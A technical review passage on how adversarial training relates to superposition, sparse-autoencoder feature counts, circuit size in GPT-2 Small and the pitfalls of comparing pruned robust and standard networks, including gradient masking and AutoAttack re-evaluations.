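The arrangement also affected whether attacks on one network worked on another. When the inputs were independent, networks trained from different random starting points arranged their classes differently, and only 5% of attacks transferred. The networks arranged their classes in nearly the same way when the inputs were strongly correlated, and 98% of attacks transferred.

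Stevinson and colleagues then trained vision transformers with a narrow layer just before the final classification. When that layer had two dimensions for the ten CIFAR-10 classes, the overlaps between class directions predicted well how an attack would affect the scores of uninvolved classes (correlation 0.89). With ten dimensions, the correlation was only 0.16. Robust accuracy at ε = 2/255 differed little, at 11.5% with two dimensions and 13.8% with ten, so giving the classes enough room to avoid overlapping did not make the classifier robust.

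Most of the wider network's vulnerability must therefore come from somewhere else, perhaps overlaps in earlier layers, which the experiment did not control. Stevinson and colleagues claim only that superposition is sufficient to make a network vulnerable, not that it is necessary. They leave to future work the question of how adversarial training affects the way features are arranged.

### Which features disappear

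Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, returned to the toy model with 100 features and 20 dimensions to find out which features adversarial training removes. In the first experiment, all the features were equally strong. The robust networks dropped more of them than the standard ones at four levels of sparsity, from 78% to 90% zeros, which Elimadi chose because the effect was consistent there. At 70% zeros or fewer, both kinds of network dropped most features, and at 98% or more, both kept them all. So even in the toy model, adversarial training reduces the number of features only at some levels of sparsity.

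For the second experiment, Elimadi labelled 30 of the 100 features "robust" in advance and multiplied their values by 6.0, and labelled the other 70 "non-robust" and multiplied theirs by 0.2. The robust network dropped exactly the 70 non-robust features at all four levels of sparsity. The standard network dropped none at the two highest levels. Elimadi concludes that adversarial training reduces superposition by making the network drop non-robust features, as Ilyas and colleagues define them.

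The match is perfect, but the non-robust features were also 30 times weaker. Squared error grows with the square of a feature's strength, so failing to rebuild a strong feature adds 900 times as much error as failing to rebuild a weak one. Dropping all 70 weak features adds only about a thirteenth as much error as dropping a single strong one. In Ilyas and colleagues' account, by contrast, a non-robust feature can be as useful on clean data as a robust one.

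The weak features were also easy to attack. At 90% sparsity, an active weak feature has a value of about 0.19, while the attacker's budget, a tenth of the average input's length, is roughly 0.9. The attacker could erase or reverse such a feature and still have most of the budget left. The standard network kept the weak features at this sparsity, so adversarial training made a difference. But the experiment doesn't show whether the robust network dropped them because they were easy to attack or because they were worth so little.

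A control that counted errors on the weak features 900 times as much in the loss could separate the two explanations. Both groups would then be equally valuable on clean inputs, but the weak features would still be easy to attack. If the robust network again dropped exactly those 70 features, vulnerability would be the better explanation.

Elimadi also argues that the dropped features had more harmful overlaps than the kept ones. The printed formula uses *WW*ᵀ. Since *W* has 20 rows and 100 columns, *WW*ᵀ is a 20 × 20 table that compares hidden units. Comparing features requires *W*ᵀ*W*, which is 100 × 100. The printed formula gives one total for each of the 20 hidden units, so it can't give separate averages for the 30 kept and 70 dropped features. The text refers to columns, so the formula may be a misprint and the calculation itself correct.

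Even with the correct table, the overlap result would be hard to interpret. Elimadi counts a feature as dropped if its direction is shorter than 0.01, and normalises the weights before measuring overlaps. If normalising means scaling every direction to length 1, the near-zero directions of dropped features become as long as the others, though their overlaps may not have affected the network. The totals also add positive and negative overlaps, which can cancel. The count of dropped features does not depend on the normalisation or the totals, so it is more reliable.

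The robust network had less superposition, but it still stored 30 features in 20 dimensions. Toy models can't show whether real networks lose features in the same way, so researchers, including Elimadi in the GPT-2 experiments, have turned to sparse autoencoders.

### Reconstructing the activations of ResNet18

Nobody knows the true list of features in a real network. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) estimates that list by learning a large set of directions and approximating each activation as a sum of a few of them. Gorton and Lewis trained SAEs on a standard ResNet18 and on robust ones that Salman and colleagues had trained on ImageNet with ℓ2 budgets of 1, 3 and 5. Each SAE could use only 8, 16 or 32 directions per activation. With the same number of directions, the SAEs reconstructed the activations of more robust networks more accurately.

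Gorton and Lewis take the SAE's lower error on robust networks as a sign of less superposition. With more features in a layer, the SAE would have more to learn and more features would be active at once, and closer packing would make them harder to tell apart. They standardised the activations first, so the result is not simply due to robust networks having smaller activations. They could not think of another change in the network that would lower the error.

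Redundancy is one possible explanation, since Nanda and colleagues found more of it in the last hidden layer of robust networks. When many units vary together, an SAE can describe them with fewer directions, however much the underlying features overlap. Standardising the activations changes their scale but does not remove these correlations. It is also somewhat unclear which layers the SAEs used, because the paper gives widths of 256 to 2,048 channels. These match ResNet50, while ResNet18's widths run from 64 to 512.

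Attacked images also activated more SAE features than clean ones. In the last stage of the network, the average rose from 126 to 351 under PGD, but only to 128 under the one-step FGSM attack. The increase under PGD fits an attack that exploits many overlaps at once. But an SAE trained on ordinary activations may use more features to represent unusual ones, so the increase might reflect the SAE's poor fit to attacked images.

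### Counting effective features

Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, used SAEs to estimate the number of features directly. For each SAE feature *i*, they added up its activation over many inputs and divided by the total for all features. This gives its share, *p*ᵢ. The number of effective features is the exponential of the entropy of these shares:

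$$F=\exp\big(H(p)\big)=\exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i\ln p_i\Big)$$

Suppose an SAE finds four features. If each has 25% of the total activation, *H* = ln 4 and *F* = 4. If the shares are 70%, 10%, 10% and 10%, *H* is about 0.25 + 0.69 = 0.94, so *F* is about 2.6. With shares of 97%, 1%, 1% and 1%, *F* is only about 1.2, although all four features still exist, because rare or weak features count for less.

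Dividing *F* by the number of units gives the degree of superposition, and values above 1 indicate superposition. In a two-unit layer, the three cases give 2.0, 1.3 and 0.6. In toy models with known features, the SAE-based estimate correlated at 0.94 with the value calculated from the weights. The absolute numbers depend on the SAE's settings, so Bereska and colleagues recommend using them only to compare networks measured in the same way.

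They applied the measure to fully connected networks, small convolutional networks and ResNet-18, after standard training and after PGD training at several budgets. If adversarial training always reduced superposition, *F* should have fallen in every case. The table shows how *F* changed relative to standard training.

| Network or task | Change in effective features |
|---|---|
| MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, two classes | Rose, up to twofold |
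| The same data, three classes | Often rose at ε = 0.1, then fell below the starting point at 0.3 |
| The same data, ten classes | Fell, by up to 60% |
| One hidden layer, 8 units or filters | Fell, whatever the number of classes |
| One hidden layer, 512 units or 64 filters | Rose, even with ten classes |
| ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, early layers | Fell, by up to 50% |
| ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, late layers | Rose, up to fourfold |

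On Fashion-MNIST, which is harder than MNIST, the results shifted towards a decrease in the number of features. In ResNet-18, the increase in the late layers shrank as the network became narrower and disappeared at a quarter of the usual width. There were exceptions. For example, fully connected networks sometimes had fewer features with two classes than with three.

Bereska and colleagues attribute the pattern to spare capacity. A wide network with an easy task has room for additional features that help it resist attacks, while a narrow network with a hard task has to drop some features. This matches the pruning experiments, in which wide robust networks lost little accuracy and very small ones sometimes failed to train. Superposition could also help explain why robust networks are harder to prune. If their features can't overlap as much, storing the same number of features takes more dimensions,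 so fewer units can be removed without harm. But nobody has shown that the extra features in wide networks help resist attacks, since the measure counts features without identifying what they do.

### Better reconstruction with more features

A network can have more features in total and still use fewer at a time, so these results don't necessarily conflict with those from ImageNet, where SAEs reconstructed robust networks more accurately. Gorton and Lewis measured how well a few features describe each image, while *F* depends on how evenly a network uses its features across all images.

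Suppose a standard layer has eight features, four of which are active in each image, and a robust layer has 16, only one of which is active in each image. Within each layer, the features are equally common and equally strong, and their directions are perpendicular. An SAE that has learned these features but can use at most two at a time captures half of the squared length of the standard layer's activations and all of the robust layer's. The robust layer therefore has the lower reconstruction error, even though its *F* is 16 and the standard layer's is 8.

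The two experiments also used different tasks. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, and ResNet-18 is a fairly small network for it. By the reasoning of Bereska and colleagues, adversarial training should reduce the number of features in that case, as Gorton and Lewis infer it did. If that reasoning is right, the results may not conflict, and the late layers of ResNet-18 may have gained features on CIFAR-10 because ten classes left plenty of capacity.

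The SAEs themselves may have contributed to the difference. Those of Bereska and colleagues minimised

$$\|x-x'\|_2^2+\lambda\|z\|_1$$

where *x* is the activation, *x*′ its reconstruction and *z* the list of feature activations. They set λ to 0.1 for every network and do not mention standardising the activations. If all the activations double, the squared error grows fourfold but the penalty only doubles, so the penalty is effectively half as strong. In a separate test on a small network, they found that a weak penalty let the SAE split features into ever more pieces as its list of directions grew. If adversarial training changes the scale of the activations, *F* could change even when the network's features do not.

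Standardising the activations and then applying both measures to the same networks would show how much of the disagreement comes from the SAEs. Repeating the measurements with several values of λ would also help, since a real difference between robust and standard networks should not depend on one setting.

### Thresholds and jumps in the number of features

The robust network has the higher feature count in some of these experiments and the lower count in others, so no single threshold on *F* can separate robust from standard networks. The toy models and the ImageNet results are compatible with a threshold, but they cover too few tasks and architectures to outweigh this inconsistency.

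Even a threshold adjusted for width and task would not always separate robust networks from standard ones. In networks with one hidden layer and ten classes, adversarial training lowered the count at 8 units and raised it at 512. If the effect changes gradually with width, a robust and a standard network would have the same count at some width in between. The counts can also match within a single architecture. In the three-class networks whose count first rose with the budget and then fell below its starting point, the count probably equaled the standard network's at some budget between 0.1 and 0.3.

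The distribution of features over layers might distinguish adversarially trained networks better than the total number does. In ResNet-18, early layers lost features and late ones gained them, so the ratio of late to early features could rise even when the total barely changes. But the effect was weaker in narrower networks, and the pattern differed in other architectures. The first layer lost the most features in fully connected networks, while the second layer lost the most in convolutional ones.

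None of these experiments used budgets close enough to zero to test whether the number of features changes abruptly there. Both toy-model studies trained their robust networks at only one budget, a tenth of the input's length. The abrupt changes that Elhage and colleagues found suggest that a feature might disappear suddenly once the attacker's budget makes it more harmful than useful. Features of different strengths would probably disappear at different budgets, so the total would fall in many small steps. Elimadi's 70 weak features all had the same strength and might disappear at almost the same budget. Training that toy model at a range of smaller budgets would show whether they do, and whether this happens as soon as the budget exceeds zero or only at a larger value.

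## How much of a language model is needed to reproduce a behaviour

Researchers use circuit discovery to measure how much of a language model takes part in a particular computation, which feature counts don't show. The method prunes the connections between components instead of individual weights. In September 2026, Elimadi used it to compare standard and robust copies of GPT-2 Small. Which copy needed fewer connections depended on how closely the pruned model had to match the full one.

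### Connections instead of weights

GPT-2 Small processes text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. Each of its 12 layers has 12 attention heads, which copy information from one token's position to another, and one multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each position separately. Every component adds its output to a running total, which later components take as input. Because the total is a sum, researchers can treat each component's contribution to each later one as a separate connection, or edge. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) counts 32,491 edges in the model, treating each head's three inputs separately. Of these edges, 31,320 lead into heads, 1,014 into MLPs and 157 into the final output.

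*Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning* (Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues, 2024) treats the search for a circuit as a pruning problem, keeping few edges while the output stays close to that of the full model. Unlike most of the pruning in earlier sections, this method involves no retraining, and it gives each removed edge the value it would have had on a second, "corrupted" prompt, rather than zero. The corrupted prompt resembles the first but has a different answer. The removed edges therefore still carry everything the two prompts share, such as the grammar, and the circuit has to supply only the information that distinguishes the prompts. So a circuit with 3% of the edges doesn't mean that the model could run on 3% of its connections.

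### Choosing between two names

Elimadi's main test uses a behaviour called indirect object identification, which means completing a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the store ..." with "Mary". The usual measure is the logit difference, the model's raw score for "Mary" minus its score for "John". Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) found in *Interpretability in the Wild* that GPT-2 Small scores the right name higher in 99.3% of cases, with an average logit difference of 3.56.

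"Interpretability in the Wild" examines how GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store ..." with "Mary". It traces most of this behaviour to 26 attention heads. Some detect that "John" occurs twice, others use this to turn attention away from "John", and a third group copies the remaining name to the output. A few heads make the right answer less likely, and some backup heads copy the name only when the usual ones are disabled.

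In Elimadi's corrupted prompts, the two names change places, so the right answer becomes "John". Faithfulness is the share of the change from corrupted to clean behaviour that a circuit with *k* edges recovers:

$$F(k)=\frac{Y(\text{circuit}_k)-Y(\text{corrupt})}{Y(\text{clean})-Y(\text{corrupt})}$$

*Y* is the logit difference, always the logit of the clean prompt's correct name minus that of the wrong name. Suppose it is 3.5 on the clean prompt and −3.5 on the corrupted one. A circuit with a logit difference of 2.8 has recovered 6.3 of the 7 points between them, so its faithfulness is 90%. At 50%, the logit difference would be zero and the circuit would favour neither name. Elimadi counts a sub-network as a circuit only if its faithfulness is at least 85%.

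### Estimating which edges matter

The direct way to find the important edges is activation patching, which corrupts one edge, reruns the model and records how much the answer changes. For GPT-2 Small, this takes 32,491 runs per prompt. Edge attribution patching, which Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023) introduced in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, estimates all the effects from two runs forward through the model and one backward. The score of the edge from component *u* to component *v* is

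$$(z'_u-z_u)^{\top}\,\nabla_v L$$

Here *z*ᵤ is the output of *u* on the clean prompt, *z*′ᵤ is its output on the corrupted one, and *L* is the negative of the logit difference. The gradient measures how fast *L* changes with the input of *v*. If corruption changes the output by 2 along one direction and the gradient in that direction is 0.3, the score is 0.6.

This assumes that the effect grows in a straight line, which is often wrong. On a task of completing code documentation, Syed and colleagues found only a weak correlation between the estimates and the true effects (R² = 0.27). Hanna and colleagues therefore developed EAP-IG, a variant that applies integrated gradients to edges by averaging the gradients at several points between the corrupted and the clean prompt. If the gradients at five points are 0.8, 0.6, 0.4, 0.2 and, at the clean prompt, 0, the original method gives the edge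 a score of zero, while EAP-IG uses the average of 0.4.

Elimadi used EAP-IG with five points and 200 prompts:

1. Run the model on each clean prompt and its corrupted partner.
2. Score all 32,491 edges and average the scores over the prompts.
3. Keep the *k* edges with the largest absolute scores and corrupt the rest.
4. Measure *F*(*k*), and repeat for 16 sizes from one edge to the full model.

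Circuit size is the first of these sizes at which faithfulness reaches a chosen target.

### Matched copies of GPT-2 Small

Elimadi first tried training from scratch, but after 9.9 billion tokens the standard model chose the right name only 55.4% of the time. Elimadi therefore started every model in the study from the published GPT-2 Small and trained it further on the same 1 billion tokens of web text, in the same order. Elimadi trained six of the models against the ten-step attack on word vectors described in the first section, with budgets of 5%, 7.5% or 10% and with the loss on attacked text making up 20% or 50% of the total.

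Adversarial training can produce a model that resists only weak attacks. An early model trained on one-step attacks had a loss of 1.20 nats under the training attack and 24.70 nats under a ten-step attack. Elimadi therefore required the losses under one-step and ten-step attacks to differ by no more than 0.10 nats. Four of the six robust models met this requirement, and the main comparison uses the one that resisted attacks best, which had the 10% budget and the 50% share.

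The robust model chose the right name in 99.4% of cases and the standard model in 99.6%. Their accuracy is nearly the same, but their behaviour may match less closely, because two models can both be right almost every time and still have quite different logit differences.

### Fewer features at one layer

Before measuring circuits, Elimadi trained sparse autoencoders on the activations entering the model's eighth block, counting from zero. Each autoencoder had 12,288 features and used an average of 32 per token. The reconstruction error was 2.65% lower for the robust model, and the ranges from three training runs did not overlap. When Elimadi scaled all activations to the same length, the difference was about 12%. This agrees with what Gorton and Lewis found in ImageNet classifiers.

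The robust model also used fewer features for the name task. At the relevant positions in the prompts, it had 1,196 active features, compared with 1,612 in the standard model. Elimadi then estimated each feature's effect on the logit difference and counted how many features accounted for 90% of the total effect. The count was 276 in the robust model and 343 in the standard one, or 23.1% and 21.3% of their active features. The robust model therefore had fewer active features but did not concentrate the task in a smaller share of them.

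Another measure, which does not use autoencoders, describes how quickly activity falls off from a layer's strongest directions to its weakest. It also indicated simpler activity in the robust models. The corresponding measure for the weights was almost constant across all seven models, ranging from 2.923 to 2.934. This fits well with Allen-Zhu and Li's idea that small changes to the weights can make a network robust, though the starting point and the short training also favour small changes.

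### Circuit size at different levels of faithfulness

The robust model needed fewer edges than the standard model at 90% and 95% faithfulness, but not at 70% or 85%. If simpler activity meant simpler computation, the robust model should have needed fewer at every level. To reach 70%, the standard model needed 512 edges and the robust model 1,000. Both needed 1,000 at 85%. At 90%, the standard model needed 4,000 and the robust model 1,000, and at 95% they needed 16,000 and 2,000. The next table shows the faithfulness scores behind these counts.

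| Edges kept | Standard | Robust |
|---|---|---|
| 128 | 0.13 | −0.09 |
| 256 | 0.32 | 0.20 |
| 512 | 0.73 | 0.61 |
| 1,000 | 0.87 | 0.91 |
| 2,000 | 0.89 | 0.97 |
| 4,000 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| 8,000 | 0.91 | 0.98 |
| 16,000 | 0.98 | 0.99 |

The standard model's first few hundred edges recover more of the behaviour, but its curve then flattens, and going from 1,000 to 8,000 edges adds only four points. Where the curve is this flat, a small difference in faithfulness corresponds to a large difference in edge count. At 1,000 edges the two models are only four points apart, but one has passed the 90% target and the other needs four times as many edges to reach it.

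Elimadi also calculated the area under each curve, which is 0.87 for the standard model and 0.60 for the robust one. The horizontal axis is logarithmic, so going from 64 to 128 edges counts as much as going from 8,000 to 16,000. Based on the reported scores, the standard model's lead grows by about 0.08 below 64 edges and 0.33 between 64 and 1,000, then shrinks by about 0.14 above 1,000. On an ordinary axis, the range above 1,000 edges would take up 97% of the width, and the robust model would have the larger area. The area is consistent with the counts at 90% and 95% because it mostly reflects sub-networks too small to reproduce the behaviour, while the counts concern sub-networks that reproduce nearly all of it.

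The small circuits may be compatible with the image experiments, even though robust networks in those experiments were usually harder to prune. The experiments mostly tested whether a pruned network could still do its whole task under attack, whereas a circuit only has to reproduce one behaviour on unaltered prompts, with all its weights intact. A robust model could need more weights overall and still use fewer connections for a single task when it isn't under attack.

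### Attack strength and a second corpus

Elimadi measured all six robust models and trained one more pair on a different collection of web text, FineWeb. The table lists the models by training budget and by the share of the loss that came from attacked text. The feature counts for the first seven models are averages over three autoencoders, so they differ slightly from the counts given above.

| Training | Loss increase under attack | Active features | Edges, 70% | Edges, 85% | Edges, 90% | Edges, 95% |
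|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 1.642 | 1,601 | 512 | 1,000 | 4,000 | 16,000 |
| 5%, share 20% | 0.655 | 1,483 | 1,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| 7.5%, share 20% | 0.556 | 1,408 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| 10%, share 20% | 0.495 | 1,371 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| 5%, share 50% | 0.494 | 1,370 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| 7.5%, share 50% | 0.413 | 1,266 | 512 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
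| 10%, share 50% | 0.362 | 1,182 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| FineWeb, standard | – | 1,549 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 4,000 | 8,000 |
| FineWeb, 10%, share 50% | – | 1,126 | 512 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 |

Every robust model needed fewer edges than its standard counterpart at 90% and 95%. At 70% the standard model needed fewer, but this result is less reliable because it reversed on FineWeb and disappeared for one of the six robust models.

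At 95%, edge counts separate robust from standard models more cleanly than in any other experiment so far. All seven robust models needed 2,000 edges, and both standard models needed at least 8,000. But all nine models share the same architecture and starting weights, and were tested on the same task. Changing only the training text halved the standard model's count, so two standard models are far too few to show where the boundary lies.

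The edge count in the same column drops to 2,000 at the mildest adversarial training and then stays there. As with the loss increases, this could be either a jump or a steep slope below a budget of 5%. Smaller changes above that budget could also be hidden, since there is no measurement between 1,000 and 2,000 edges. The feature counts have no such gaps and fall more gradually. The mildest adversarial training achieved 77% of the total reduction in vulnerability but only 28% of the total reduction in active features, which suggests a difference in degree, at least for features. Lowering both the budget and the share of attacked text, currently 20%, towards zero would show whether the edge count really jumps.

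In Elimadi's other task, Greater-Than, the model completes a year in sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1741 to the year 17". It should put more probability on endings above 41 than on the others. The robust model needed 2,000 edges to reach 95% and the standard one needed 8,000, but both reached 90% with 256. Adversarial training also made the model worse at this task. It gave correct endings 0.442 more probability than wrong ones, compared with 0.671 for the standard model. Elimadi therefore doesn't use this task to support the main claim, which leaves only one behaviour on which the two models are well matched.

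### How firm the edge counts are

The robust model's faithfulness rises to 0.97 at 2,000 edges and then falls to 0.92 at 4,000. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (Wu, Tonin and Cevher, 2026) reports that such dips are common and uses a "pessimistic" score, which gives each circuit the worst result among all circuits of its size or larger. By this score, the robust model reaches 95% only at 8,000 edges, and the standard model at 16,000. The robust model's advantage at 95% therefore shrinks from eightfold to twofold, a single step on Elimadi's grid. Its fourfold advantage at 90% does not change.

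The scores of the smallest circuits are another reason for doubt. With only one, two or four edges, almost the entire model is corrupted, so the formula should give a value near 0. The reported values are −0.97 for the standard model and −0.98 for the robust one at all three sizes. Elimadi suggests that negative scores come from edges with harmful effects. They could also come from dividing the circuit's logit difference by the clean one without subtracting the corrupted baseline. Exchanging the names reverses the model's answer, so this calculation would give about −1.

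If that is what happened, the printed formula would raise the scores at 1,000 edges from 0.87 to 0.93 for the standard model and from 0.91 to 0.95 for the robust one. Both would then reach 90% with 1,000 edges. To reach 95%, the robust model would still need far fewer edges, 1,000 against 4,000 or 8,000 for the standard model, and its score would stay above 95% when it later dips. The explanation is uncertain because the Greater-Than scores start at 0, and only the code could show whether it is correct.

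Elimadi ran the circuit search once per model on one set of prompts, and did not measure how much the result varies between training runs. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, recommend at least 100 repetitions on resampled prompts. When they did this with three models and three tasks, two circuits for the same behaviour shared on average only 56% of their combined edges. The number of edges might vary less than which edges are chosen, but the standard model's curve is so flat that a shift of one or two points can double the number.

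The mix of prompts matters too. Half of Elimadi's prompts mention the names in the order Mary, John, John, Mary and half in the order John, Mary, John, Mary, where the last name is the answer. In *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026), Wu and colleagues found that GPT-2 Small uses different circuits for differently worded versions of this task. Circuits with 5% of the edges, found with the original attribution method, had a faithfulness of −0.12 on the first order and 0.12 on the second. A circuit for the mixture has to work on both orders. The robust model might therefore need fewer edges because it handles the two orders more similarly, rather than because either computation is smaller. Measuring how many edges each order needs separately would test this.

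### A smaller circuit or an easier search

EAP-IG finds a circuit that works, but not necessarily the smallest one. On the name task, Hanna and colleagues found that EAP-IG's circuits levelled off at a faithfulness of about 0.6, while those from activation patching passed 0.8. Bhaskar and colleagues used gradient descent to learn which edges to keep, much as HYDRA learns which weights to keep. On a version of the task with many sentence patterns, their circuits had 2.65 times fewer edges than those of the next-best method at the same faithfulness. The choice of method can therefore matter nearly as much as the fourfold difference between the standard and robust models at 90%.

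Using the same method for both models doesn't remove the problem, because the method may suit one better. Adversarial training tends to smooth a network's gradients, and attribution patching relies on gradients to predict the effect of a large change, so its estimates could be more accurate for the robust model. If so, the method would rank the standard model's useful edges too low and need thousands of extra edges to include them all. Activation patching on both models would avoid the gradient estimates, and it is practical for a model as small as GPT-2 Small.

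Elimadi also tried a second attribution method, EAP-GP. It gave negative areas for both models, −0.97 for the standard one and −0.70 for the robust one, which reverses the earlier order. This is weak evidence, because Elimadi had no public reference version to work from when writing the program and could not rule out a bug. A more informative check was to choose edges so that the circuit stays connected. This raised the area under the EAP-IG curve by 0.81, three times the gap between the standard and robust models.

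Robustness could also affect the faithfulness score itself. When a 1,000-edge circuit is tested, the other 31,491 edges carry signals from the wrong prompt. Most of these signals are probably weak, and adversarial training makes a model less sensitive to many small disturbances at once. The standard model may need 16,000 edges partly because these signals disturb it more, even if most of the 16,000 do little for the task. One could measure this effect by adding random disturbances of equal size to the weak edges of both models.

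Other ways of disabling edges could give different results. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, 2024) tested the 26-head circuit of Wang and colleagues, which originally had a faithfulness score of 87%. The score ranged from below 0% to above 100%, depending on whether they disabled heads or edges and which replacement values they used. Even a circuit with a high score may not be the right mechanism. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) reports that faithfulness sometimes ranks the worse of two circuits higher, even when both are the same size and come from the same method.

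No other group appears to have published a replication or reply by early December 2026. The most useful replication would use models that did not start from the same weights. All of Elimadi's models inherited their solution to the name task from GPT-2 Small, so the experiment shows how brief adversarial training modifies an existing circuit. A model trained adversarially from scratch might solve the task differently, but judging by Elimadi's failed attempt, it would probably need more than 9.9 billion tokens to learn the task at all.

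## What a pruning comparison can and cannot show

A gap between robust and standard networks under pruning is evidence of a difference in kind only if it is not caused by the choice of measure, unequal training or a weak attack. The gap must also reflect how the networks compute, because two networks that compute exactly the same function can respond very differently to the same pruning rule. Even a gap that meets these conditions may be a difference of degree.

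### Points, proportions and error rates

In a hypothetical comparison, pruning lowers a standard network's clean accuracy from 95% to 85% and a robust network's robust accuracy from 50% to 42%. The table shows four ways to express these losses, assuming ten equally common classes.

| Measure of loss | Standard | Robust |
|---|---|---|
| Points of accuracy lost | 10 | 8 |
| Share of starting accuracy lost | 10.5% | 16% |
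| Share of accuracy above chance lost | 11.8% | 20% |
| Growth of the error rate | 3-fold | 1.16-fold |

The robust network loses fewer percentage points of accuracy but a larger share of its original accuracy, so which network looks more fragile depends on the scale. No single scale is the correct one. Percentage points measure how many more mistakes a network makes, proportions measure how much of its accuracy it keeps, and error growth matters most to someone planning around failures.

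The same problem affects real results. In Sehwag and colleagues' HYDRA experiments, magnitude pruning at 99% reduced clean accuracy more in the robust VGG-16 than in the standard one, both in percentage points and proportionally. But the robust network's error rate grew 2.1-fold, from 17.3% to 36.8%, while the standard network's grew 2.8-fold, from about 5% to 14%.

A ranking of two networks by how much accuracy they lose to pruning is the same on every scale if both start at the same accuracy, or if the one that starts higher ends lower. Robust networks usually have lower accuracy than standard ones both before and after pruning, so their ranking may depend on the scale.

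The horizontal axis of a pruning curve is a similar choice. Going from 90% to 99% sparsity removes another 9% of the original weights but leaves a tenth as many. The attack budget also matters, since the most robust pruning method in Piras and colleagues' benchmark changed with the size of the perturbation.

### What has to match before pruning

Matching clean accuracy removes much of the problem of scale, but it can introduce other differences. Stopping the standard network's training early, for example, could match the accuracies but would make the two networks differ in training length. It is safer to train several networks of each kind to different accuracies and compare the pruning curves where the starting accuracies overlap.

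Training length matters partly because of weight decay, a common setting that shrinks every weight slightly at each training step. With a learning rate of 0.1 and a weight decay of 0.0005, plain gradient descent multiplies each weight by 0.99995 per step, in addition to the change from the loss. A weight that has no effect on the loss shrinks to 37% of its size after 20,000 steps and to 14% after 40,000. With a decay of 0.0001, it keeps 67% of its size after 40,000 steps. A network with more training or stronger decay can therefore have more weights near zero, whether or not it was trained adversarially.

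The same weight decay setting may affect robust and standard networks differently, because its effect depends on how strong the decay is relative to the gradient of the loss, and adversarial training changes that gradient. Repeating the comparison at several decay strengths would test whether the gap between the two kinds of network persists.

A pruning comparison should use networks of equal width, because wider networks have more weights to spare. Their spare capacity may still differ, since classifying attacked images is a harder task. Repeating the comparison at several widths would show whether a robust network simply behaves like a narrower standard one. Elimadi's GPT-2 experiments matched more of these conditions than most comparisons have.

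The comparison also has to use the same measure for both networks. Comparing one network's clean accuracy with the other's robust accuracy mixes the effect of training with the difficulty of the test. Robust accuracy at the usual perturbation budget is unsuitable because a standard network has almost none even before pruning. Clean accuracy works for both networks, but it can miss a loss of robustness. A good compromise is to report accuracy at a series of budgets from zero upwards, including some small enough that the standard network is well above chance before pruning.

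### Gradient masking

Gradient masking occurs when the gradient that PGD follows is too small, noisy or misleading to guide the attack to harmful changes that do exist. The network then looks more robust than it is.

Changing the scale of a network's outputs can be enough to make an attack fail. Suppose a two-class network scores the correct class 5 points above the wrong one. It gives the wrong class a probability of about 0.7%, which leaves a small but usable gradient. Multiplying the final layer by 30 raises the lead to 150 without changing any of the network's answers. The wrong class's probability is now about 10⁻⁶⁵, which single-precision arithmetic rounds to zero. The computed gradient is also zero, so PGD does not move the image if it starts there. The network seems to resist the attack, but the same altered images would still fool it.

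Pruning and retraining can change the scale of a network's outputs and the smoothness of its gradients. These changes can cause gradient masking, where a weak gradient-based attack fails even though the network is still vulnerable. A comparison that uses only one such attack may therefore overstate how much robustness remains after pruning. Masking could also explain some of the small gains against one-step attacks that standard networks seemed to get from ordinary pruning. AutoAttack reduces this risk because one of its four attacks does not use gradients.

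*Samples on Thin Ice* (Piras, Pintor and colleagues, 2023) uses AutoAttack to retest three pruning methods on CIFAR-10: HYDRA, ATMC (which combines pruning with other kinds of compression) and the method of Ye and colleagues. The table shows the new robust accuracies (%) beside the earlier ones, which were either originally reported or measured with the method's own code.

| Method and network | Reported, 90% sparsity | Reported, 95% | AutoAttack, 90% | AutoAttack, 95% |
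|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATMC, ResNet-34 | 43.8 | 43.2 | 38.2 | 36.3 |
| ATMC, ResNet-18 | 41.8 | 42.8 | 36.9 | 35.7 |
| Ye and colleagues, ResNet-18 | 43.4 | 44.2 | 44.1 | 43.0 |
| Ye and colleagues, VGG-16 | 43.6 | 44.0 | 40.5 | 38.2 |
| HYDRA, WideResNet-28-4 | 55.2 | 54.2 | 52.8 | 50.9 |
| HYDRA, VGG-16 | 49.5 | 48.7 | 46.7 | 45.1 |

AutoAttack gave a lower figure for 11 of the 12 pruned networks, by up to 7.05 points. The new tests used only 1,000 images, so each result has a standard error of about 1.6 points, and some of the smaller differences could be due to chance.

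In the original figures, robust accuracy rose in three of the six pairs when sparsity increased from 90% to 95%, and the average change was almost zero. Under AutoAttack, robust accuracy fell in all six pairs, by 1.7 points on average. The weaker tests therefore overestimated robustness in general and also failed to detect the robustness lost to additional pruning.

Piras and colleagues attribute the overestimate to weak attacks but did not test for gradient masking, so the original attacks may simply have used too few steps. They also did not run the same comparison on the unpruned networks. Some of the overestimate probably existed before pruning, but it grew with sparsity in all six pairs, which suggests that pruning added to it.

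### Which images pruning affects

Piras and colleagues also examined which predictions changed. For each of the 10,000 test images, they estimated the smallest alteration that would change the unpruned network's answer, which measures how close the image is to the decision boundary. They then compared images that only the unpruned network classified correctly with images that both versions classified correctly. When one image is drawn at random from each group, the one misclassified after pruning is closer to the boundary in 89% to 96% of cases, depending on the network.

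Pruning also corrected some mistakes, again mostly on images near the boundary. In the ResNet-18 pruned to 90% with the method of Ye and colleagues, 3.7% of images went from right to wrong and 5.0% from wrong to right. Clean accuracy rose by only 1.3 points, although pruning changed whether the network was right on nearly 9% of images. Accuracy can therefore stay almost the same even when many predictions change.

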